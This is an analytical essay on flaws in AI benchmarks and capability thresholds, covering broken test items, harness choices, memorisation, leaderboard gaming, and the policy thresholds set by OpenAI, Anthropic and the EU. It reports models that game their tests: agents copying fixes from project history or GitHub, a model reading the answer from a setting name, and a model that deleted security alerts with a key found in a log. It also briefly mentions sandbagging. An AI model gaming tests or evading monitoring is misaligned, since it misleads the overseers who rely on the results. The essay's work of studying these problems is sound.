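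*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July, describes OpenAI's audit of the 731 public problems in SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each flagged problem. The 200 problems judged broken in this review made up 27.4% of the benchmark. In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged problem and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

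The two reviews are not fully independent, since both examined the same 286 problems and neither examined the other 445. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%. The LessWrong audit found lenient tests more often than any other fault, perhaps because it drew its sample at random, whereas OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts.

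OpenAI also had a commercial reason to dislike the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a ranking of coding agents by the analysis firm Artificial Analysis. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro when running the GPT-5.5 model, but between 64 and 84 on the other tests in the ranking. After Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with a newer test in June, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, ahead of Anthropic's agent running Claude Opus 4.8, at 73. The LessWrong audit had independently found the same kinds of fault in SWE-bench Pro months earlier, but the 30% estimate is OpenAI's own.

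### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a single number, and gets one point if this matches the stored answer and none otherwise. If the stored answer is wrong, every correct solution scores zero.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a corrected version in June. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected or removed 19 of 50 problems (38%).

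The audit covered the whole benchmark, so the 42% needs no adjustment for sampling, unlike OpenAI's 59.4%. The final count was also higher than the AI review's first estimate, which suggests that most of the original flags were sound. But Epoch was checking its own work, and its changelog gives only the number of corrections, not how many problems had wrong answers and how many had unclear wording.

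Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which draws on Epoch's announcements, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same. The old version was therefore usually reliable for choosing the better of two models, but it understated how close models were to solving such problems.

### What a required score means on a faulty benchmark

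A faulty problem looks like a very hard one because capable models keep failing it. If no model can pass the 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified, the highest possible score is 83.6%, so the score of 80.9% that seemed to show slowing progress was already close to the limit.

A model that needs 80% must pass 400 of the 500 problems. How well it has to do on the 418 without a known fault depends on how many faulty ones it also passes:

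| Faulty problems passed | Other problems needed for a score of 80% | Share of the 418 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 96% |
| 31 | 369 | 88% |
| 82 | 318 | 76% |

The middle row uses a real number from OpenAI, which found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. A later model that has memorised more of the hidden details can reach 80% with less skill than an earlier model needed, even though the benchmark and the required score are the same.

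Scores can exceed the limit, as they have on SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its public problems rose in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 problems solved. The agents' review found only 531 problems that weren't broken, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken problems. Lenient tests could account for about 30 of these. In the other 26 or more, the model must have met a requirement that the reviewers thought unreasonable, by guessing it, remembering it or finding the answer. The same calculation with the engineers' figures leaves at least 36.

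Repairing a benchmark can make a required score easier to reach. If the errors in the first version of FrontierMath had made all 147 affected problems unpassable, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%. That person could not have reached a required score of 60% in May, but could easily have done so in June, after the repairs. Anyone who sets a required score should therefore name the version of the benchmark and recalculate the score when the version changes.

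### Two scores for one model on the same day

Even when a benchmark's items are sound, the same model can get very different scores if the tester changes the harness. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of simple two-dimensional games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. A model's score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

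ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results for Astra, both published on the day OpenAI released the model. In the Standard harness, the model decides which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the record when it gets long, a step called compaction. ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort:

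| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

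The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to work out the game again on every move.

OpenAI had argued for the second harness five weeks earlier, after an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes much of the model's confusion to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models to work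 with both features and uses both in its products, so it considers a test without them a poor guide to what customers get.

ARC Prize replies that giving every model the same minimal harness is the fairest way to compare models from different companies. It also believes that a future system with general, human-level intelligence should be able to solve these games in such a harness. It now publishes both scores.

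Both sides have a point because they are measuring different things. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, a model has an ability if it succeeds reliably under some set of conditions, so 99.9% is good evidence that Astra can play these games, but not that it is better than a rival tested under worse conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. The article also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when it used a harness built by the chip maker Nvidia. If several models can finish the games with a suitable harness, the benchmark no longer distinguishes them under those conditions.

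The Next Web concludes that an assembled system achieved the 99.9% score, while OpenAI sells a model. But the 62.7% score also came from an assembled system, though a plainer one. The same harness can also disadvantage some models more than others. A model trained to rely on hidden reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning than a model trained to write everything down.

The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparisons with people, since people remember what they were thinking a move ago. In that harness, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize on this result and on Astra "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", but the quotation doesn't mention the harness.

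### Answers that models had already seen

OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized from SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 the official repair to each problem and 15 turns to draw details out of the other model, and used a separate judge model to check that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some problems or repairs. Gemini reproduced the exact text pattern that one repair had introduced, though it had been given little more than the problem's identification code.

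This method can show that a model saw particular problems during training, but not how many points it gained as a result. The 31 nearly impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved give a better indication of that. One required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software had gained this setting around version 4.1.

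Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points on the benchmark. The true benefit of memorisation could be smaller, because some passes may have been good guesses, and a programmer who had read the release notes would also know about `edit_only`. It could also be larger, because memory helps on sound problems too, where a memorised repair looks the same as one the model worked out itself.

Leaks are also hard to rule out. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable across types of leak, stages of training and degrees of access to the model. They also cite Deng and colleagues, who hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions and found that some commercial models could guess it, which is difficult to explain unless the models had seen the questions. OpenAI's check of SWE-bench Pro found fewer and milder signs of memorisation, and no model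 reproduced a complete repair. Given the review's findings, however, even a clean result would not prove that nothing leaked.

Models can also find the answers during a test. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied the correct fix from the project's history, and METR has caught an agent finding the human solution on GitHub. Testers can catch these leaks by reading the record of the run, and prevent many of them by removing the project's history and internet access.

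Keeping the questions private helps against both routes, as long as nobody has privileged access. Most FrontierMath problems are unpublished, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Outsiders therefore have to trust that OpenAI didn't train on the problems, though its access doesn't show that it did.

### Submitting many versions and publishing one

Developers can also raise a score without knowing any of the questions. Chatbot Arena, which turns visitors' votes into chess-style ratings, let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of its comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month.

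The large companies also received more of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the prompts and votes through their models' comparisons. To test how much such data helps, they trained a model on different mixtures. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test drawn from Arena prompts, was 23.5% with no Arena data in the mixture and 49.9% with 70%.

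Several authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say the study grew out of Cohere's experience of submitting models. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference later accepted the paper, so it has had some outside scrutiny.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes much of the paper. It replies that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit variants. It objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the gain there is weak evidence of how humans would vote. It also rejects a simulation in which testing 20 variants added about 100 points to a rating. It estimates that the best of 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

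A rough calculation supports the smaller figure for luck alone. With 3,000 votes and evenly matched opponents, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.25/3,000), or 0.9 percentage points, which equals about 6 rating points. The luckiest of 50 equally good variants will score about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, above the average.

The larger figure is based on the assumption that the variants really differ. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 53 points, the best of 20 will be about 100 points above the average, and new votes won't remove that lead. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, treats this as a good thing, because a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model.

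That defence works only if voters prefer the variants that are better in the sense readers care about. If the variants differ mostly in length or friendliness, the developer has selected the style that voters like, and the rating rises without any gain in ability. Neither side measured how much of the difference between real variants was stylistic, so the size of the Goodhart effect is unknown. The training experiment shows that Arena data helps on Arena-like prompts, but Singh and colleagues would need other kinds of tests to show that it doesn't help elsewhere.

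The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that an early reply from LMArena did not address what he saw as the main point, that companies could quietly withdraw variants that did badly. By September 2025, LMArena had changed its policy to mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, and to keep a public list of retired models. The preliminary label addresses high scores that come from luck. Providers can still test several variants and withdraw them, and LMArena shares the results of those tests only with the provider. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit of perhaps three variants at a time and for permanent publication of every score.

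Developers can make similar choices in their own announcements. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. The FrontierMath score listed for a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call it "benchmaxxing" when a company re-runs tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI disagrees that such changes imply gaming, since the model version, harness and marking often change in the last hours before a launch. He suggests that companies say what changed whenever they revise a figure, which would help readers tell whether the company had corrected an error or chosen different test conditions.

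### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

Maintainers also want code that is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. Tests that don't check for these qualities lack construct validity as a measure of finished software work, even if they grade every repair correctly.

METR has twice compared whether a model's code passes a project's tests with whether the project could accept it. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the repairs and found none that a project could accept without changes. Only 4 of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, and all 4 lacked adequate tests of their own. One of the 4 also didn't do its main job. METR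 guessed that each of the 4 would need about 26 more minutes of human work.

Four repairs are too few to estimate a rate. If half of all passing repairs were acceptable, a random sample of four would contain no acceptable ones about one time in sixteen. METR's staff were also standing in for the people who actually decide whether to accept a repair.

The second study was METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting it.) Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models, covering 95 of the 500 problems. METR mixed in 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, and didn't tell the reviewers which were which.

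The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score and rescaled the models' results, so a model whose repairs the maintainers accepted 34% of the time scored 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests (standard error 2.7), and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. Without the rescaling, the gap was 35 points.

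The rescaling assumes that whatever led maintainers to reject a third of the human repairs affected the AI repairs equally. If maintainers approved some human repairs because they recognised them from the project's history, the 68% acceptance rate is too high and the rescaled gap is too large. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any repair that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 problems and found one exception. But METR hadn't chosen those problems at random, and with a sample that small the true rate of exceptions could be nearly 20%.

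OpenAI's audit, published two weeks earlier, gives some reason to doubt the assumption, since it found tests that could reject correct repairs in at least 16.4% of the same benchmark. Such a test affects the comparison only if it rejects a model's repair that the maintainer would accept. Each such case would narrow the gap, but it would take a great many to close it.

Maintainers gave different reasons for rejecting repairs that had passed the tests. Some repairs didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which better tests would catch. Others worked but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. METR thinks better instructions might prevent many of these style and convention problems. It also points out that the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The study shows that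 a passing score overstates how much usable code these agents produced, but it doesn't show that they couldn't have produced more.

METR also calculated 50% time horizons from the same repairs, once with the tests' verdicts and once with the maintainers':

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
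| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but joint last by the maintainers, who rejected more of its repairs than of Anthropic's models' repairs for poor code quality. The differences of a few minutes in the last column are unreliable, because the problems cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extend the curves beyond the data. METR is confident only that the tests give much longer horizons than the maintainers' decisions do.

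Developers now often train models with rewards from automatic tests, and METR suggested in 2025 that this could make models better at whatever such tests can check than at the rest of the work. That would be a Goodhart effect, but the gap between test scores and maintainers' scores isn't enough to show one, since tests that ignore readability would overstate usefulness even if nobody had trained on them. A gap that widened from one model to the next would be stronger evidence. Maintainers' scores rose more slowly than test scores by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no widening.

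## Capability thresholds in company policies and law

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards, and the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable models. The company policies describe their thresholds in words. OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for example, covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. No test measures that directly, so the company has to choose a proxy test and decide what score counts as reaching the threshold.

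### From a policy phrase to a required score

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend an order for these choices. They wrote it at Pattern Labs, a company that tests models for developers and has since been renamed Irregular. Their advice comes from practice, and they haven't tested it experimentally.

They start with the decision that the test will inform, then build a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. The tester uses it to pick the abilities that would help such a person most, and then the level at which each ability becomes dangerous. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of a model that could help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official worries only about insiders, who already have general programming skill and knowledge of the site, so those abilities don't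 matter. Insiders lack the ability to move from one machine to another inside the network, and a possible threshold is doing this with a high probability of evading standard security software.

On their account, a good threshold is reasonably easy to measure, corresponds closely to the threat, and lets experts agree on whether a model has crossed it. They want people to debate the threshold before the test, when nobody knows the scores. They also advise testing somewhat below and above the threshold, so that testers can see when a model is approaching it.

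OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's safety tests, applies a similar procedure to biology. OpenAI reasons that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, especially the kind that people learn at the bench and rarely write down. Its tests therefore ask models to find and correct mistakes in laboratory work. The required scores, which OpenAI calls "indicative thresholds", come from the results of human experts:

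| Test | Required score | Astra's score | Astra's score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column includes a safety margin. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. With refusals counted as successes, Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution.

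This margin determined the result on the tacit knowledge test. Astra's score corresponds to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions, and passing requires 48. Astra would also pass under a milder assumption. If it had done as well on the refused questions as on the other 44, it would have scored 86%, above the 80% needed.

Whether a model passes also depends on which expert sets the required score. On ProtocolQA, that is an expert at the 80th percentile. The median expert scored 42%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). With a required score of 42%, Astra would pass if refusals counted as successes and narrowly fail if they didn't. The threat model doesn't determine whether a novice needs help from a median expert or a better one.

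These thresholds do well on two of Gekker and colleagues' criteria, since the tests are easy to run and anyone can see whether a score is above 54%. They are less closely linked to the threat, because a model that outscores most experts on written questions may still be of little use to someone without the hands-on skill to follow its advice. OpenAI accepts that studies of people working in laboratories could change its conclusion. It also suspects that two of the tests Astra passed, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, are close to saturation, the point at which most new models do so well that their scores no longer distinguish them.

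OpenAI's next level, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests for this level. OpenAI says thresholds are difficult to set for three of the tests, and for those it uses provisional figures based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. One test asks the model to predict mutations in a virus that infects bacteria, so it is only an indirect measure of the threat.

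An older test for the same level had a simpler fault. The model had to identify which of five protein designs would bind to a target, but it wasn't told that only one would. Some intermediate versions of the model inferred this from a setting whose name included "single_true". Astra scored zero on the test, which OpenAI is retiring.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the High level in cybersecurity

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It might automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of software flaws that matter to attackers. OpenAI examined past attacks that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently.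 It chose one test for each:

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding exploits | Professional hacking puzzles | Same as its successor | Same as its predecessor |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench, flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Whole attacks | Cyber Range, simulated networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the required score on all three tests. OpenAI calls these scores "canary thresholds" and considers reaching them necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the tests are easier than real operations. In Cyber Range, for instance, the targets lack the defences and monitoring that might disrupt a real attack.

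OpenAI says that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to count as High. But the two models were only 3 percentage points apart on CVE-Bench, the test of consistency. OpenAI ran 34 problems three times each, so the gap is about three attempts in 102, which chance could easily produce.

The improvement on Cyber Range is larger, but it is weak evidence of consistency, because a model passes a scenario if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model with a 10% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt would pass about 81% of the time.

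OpenAI also had to decide how to treat shortcuts in its scoring. In one scenario, the model finished the task by using a key it found in a log file to delete the security alerts it had set off. After OpenAI closed the loophole, the model failed. A real attacker would use such a key, so the patched scenario tests the intended skill more cleanly but is perhaps a less realistic attack.

Some outside results did not support the High rating. Irregular gave GPT-5.3-Codex a set of multi-stage attacks called CyScenarioBench, and the model completed none of them. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High rating as "a conservative deployment posture" that canary thresholds may trigger. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left out this qualification when he announced "our first model that hits 'high'"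 (Fortune, 2026).

"Cannot rule out" is a much lower standard of proof than "has reached", and there can be good reasons to use it. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards cost 1 unit, while going without necessary ones costs 20. If p is the probability that the model is High, the safeguards are worthwhile when

20p > 1 − p,

which means when p is above 1/21, or about 5%. A company with these costs should treat a model as High even if it thinks the model probably isn't. Readers should then take the label as a decision about safeguards rather than an estimate of ability.

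### GPT-6 Astra and "many hardened systems"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) used the same phrase about Astra and the Critical level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI began pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dropped the qualification and called Astra the company's first Critical model.

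OpenAI had retired the tests that supported the High rating in February, the hacking puzzles and CVE-Bench, because they were saturated. Astra also got a perfect score on one of their replacements, ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. In this benchmark, a model must turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, and Astra may have remembered some of them. In one task, it couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, but it recalled a different one from 2024 and used that.

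OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws, so memory is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

The strongest evidence came from trials on real software, in which OpenAI's security experts watched Astra work but could not give it ideas. Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a second trial, Astra started with an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system and gained full control in less than 12 hours.

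It is unclear whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" systems. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also failed all seven of the hardest challenges. These results may differ from OpenAI's because the two companies defined "hardened" differently, or because Astra had more resources in OpenAI's trials, where it could use up to 64 sub-agents (helper copies working in parallel).

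The definition leaves "many" and "hardened" undefined, so experts can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether Astra is Critical. That makes it a poor threshold by Gekker and colleagues' third criterion. The trials are still more informative than the benchmark scores, because a working attack on an official browser release is itself an example of the danger. OpenAI had to judge whether success on two such targets would extend to many others, and it seems reasonable to assume that it would, given the harm a mistake could cause.

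### How METR judged self-improvement without a reliable horizon

The Preparedness Framework also has levels for AI self-improvement. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were unreliable, so it used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores to judge that the model was close to its rivals and therefore below the Critical level. METR also concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

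An unreliable measurement can still be enough to tell which side of a threshold something is on, if the threshold is far enough away. Bathroom scales that may be wrong by 20 kilograms are good enough to establish that a person weighs less than a tonne. METR's argument works the same way, provided the leading models are all well short of automating AI research.

The trend is the weaker part of the evidence because extrapolation would miss a sudden break from it, which a safety test should catch. The benchmark scores could have revealed such a break, but they came from the company under evaluation. METR notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information, and it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

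OpenAI later placed Astra below High, the lower of the two levels for self-improvement. High means roughly the ability of a good mid-career research engineer. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra had to find the causes of 41 real bugs that had held up the company's researchers for hours or days. It scored 78%, below the indicative threshold. OpenAI had replaced its earlier tests because one was nearly saturated and another contained problems that no model could solve under the test conditions.

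### Anthropic's comparisons with earlier models

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1, for help with known weapons, and CB-2, for help with new ones. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company also says Opus 5 hasn't crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It gives three reasons: Opus 5 is about as good at this work as Claude Mythos 5, it isn't close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers, and it doesn't speed up progress dramatically.

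Such comparisons save work, but some are stronger than others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 makes a strong one. Sonnet 5 is less capable than models the company had already assessed, so if those models are below the threshold, Sonnet 5 should be too. This holds as long as Sonnet 5 is also weaker at the specific ability the threshold covers.

Calling two models "comparable" gives weaker support, because small differences add up. After five successive improvements of 15%, a model is about twice as good as the original. The judgement about the original model also has to be sound. Anthropic decided in June 2026 that Mythos 5 hadn't reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

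Anthropic had already begun to run out of tests that could rule out dangerous abilities. With an experimental harness, Claude Opus 4.6 made one program run 427 times as fast, well above the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic associated with about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic still judged that the model couldn't do the job of a junior researcher, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey was small and wasn't independent, since the respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model, though people who work with a model every day may know more about its weaknesses than any benchmark can measure.

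In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi thought that Anthropic had been right to release the model but that its process was breaking down. Anthropic had raised a similar concern when it promised to meet the stricter standard for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. It said it wanted to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* follows from that promise.

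The RSP changed in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, version 3.0 of the policy puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and more on overall risk. Mythos Preview had saturated many of the tests, so the finding that catastrophic risk remained low depended partly on judgement.

This goes against the advice of Gekker and colleagues, who prefer capability thresholds to risk thresholds because experts can more easily agree on whether a model has crossed one. But an overall assessment can include things that a capability test leaves out. In September, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk (the risk from harmful actions that a model takes on its own) from "very low" to "low" for Mythos 5.1 because its models had misbehaved in a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests, not because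 of a higher score. The drawback is that two careful people could disagree about which rating the same incidents justify.

### The EU's moving line and its fixed one

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test these models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises whenever somebody releases a more advanced model.

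Article 51 adds a fixed line. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic sums that a computer performs. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per weight per token. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need

6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP,

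which is well over the line. With 100 billion weights and the same text, it would need 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> and fall just below.

The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of weights, the size and quality of the training data, the compute, the types of input and output, and benchmark results, with attention to how independently the model works and how well it learns new tasks. The Commission also considers the model's impact on the EU market, which is presumed to be high once the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and the number of registered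 end users. The Annex doesn't specify how much each criterion counts, so the Commission decides how to combine them.

Three invented models illustrate how the moving and fixed lines can disagree. Suppose that a score within 5 points of the current leader counts as matching the most advanced models:

| Model | Its score | Leader's score | Training compute | Moving line | Compute line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
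| P, released in year 1 | 70 | 70 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Above | Above |
| Q, released in year 3 | 70 | 90 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Below | Above |
| R, released in year 3 | 90 | 90 | 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Above | Below |

P and Q have the same ability, but Q falls below the moving line because other models have improved. If a score of 70 is enough to help someone build a weapon, Q could still do as much harm as P. A moving line makes more sense if the main worry is unfamiliar risks, since regulators and users will know least about the newest models. R is the most capable of the three, but it stays below the compute line because it was trained more efficiently. The Commission could still designate it under Annex XIII, but it would first have to recognize that the model deserves attention.

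Compute is more practical than benchmarks as a threshold because developers can estimate it before training begins and don't have to agree on test items, a harness or a scoring rule. But it is a poor proxy for ability, and it gets worse as methods improve. A developer can make a model more capable while staying below 10<sup>25</sup> by using better data, or by letting the model reason for longer before each answer, which uses compute after training. The Act partly addresses this. Its recitals count the compute used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model, and the Commission can change the threshold as technology develops.

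The presumption works best as a way for regulators to choose which models to examine first. It is a poor measure of capability, because models trained with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations fall on opposite sides of the threshold despite having practically the same amount of training.

### Commitment, false precision and revision

The main argument for thresholds is that they commit a company in advance. Once a model is finished and customers are waiting, its developer has strong reasons to interpret an awkward result generously. A threshold set earlier leaves less room for this. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, long before any of its models approached the Critical level. In August 2026, it announced new restrictions on Astra the day after concluding that the model might be Critical.

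Thresholds can also give people time to prepare. In the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI said that the model hadn't reached the High threshold for cybersecurity but that it expected a future model to reach it soon. It first applied the safeguards for that threshold about three months later, with GPT-5.3-Codex.

A company's advance commitment is worth less if the company also defines the threshold, chooses the tests and interprets the results. Legal duties are harder to escape. The EU's compute threshold gives regulators a clear trigger, but compute is a cruder proxy for capability than test results. Outside testers such as METR and Irregular add some independence, but neither had the power to decide how OpenAI classified its models.

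Critics can also object that numerical thresholds give an impression of precision that the evidence doesn't support. OpenAI chose a threshold of 0.60 for one of its biological tests, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts. A result of 0.59 would mean much the same as one of 0.61. A reasonable reply is that a threshold can still be useful for triggering a closer investigation, as OpenAI's canary thresholds are meant to do, provided it triggers the investigation early enough. The objection is much stronger if a company treats a score slightly below the threshold as proof that a model is safe.

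Developers might also gain from staying below a safety threshold, whereas on a leaderboard they gain from a high score, and those just short of a pass mark gain most from inflating theirs. A developer could get a low score by putting little effort into eliciting the model's capabilities. OpenAI acknowledges that its results are a lower bound on what Astra can do.

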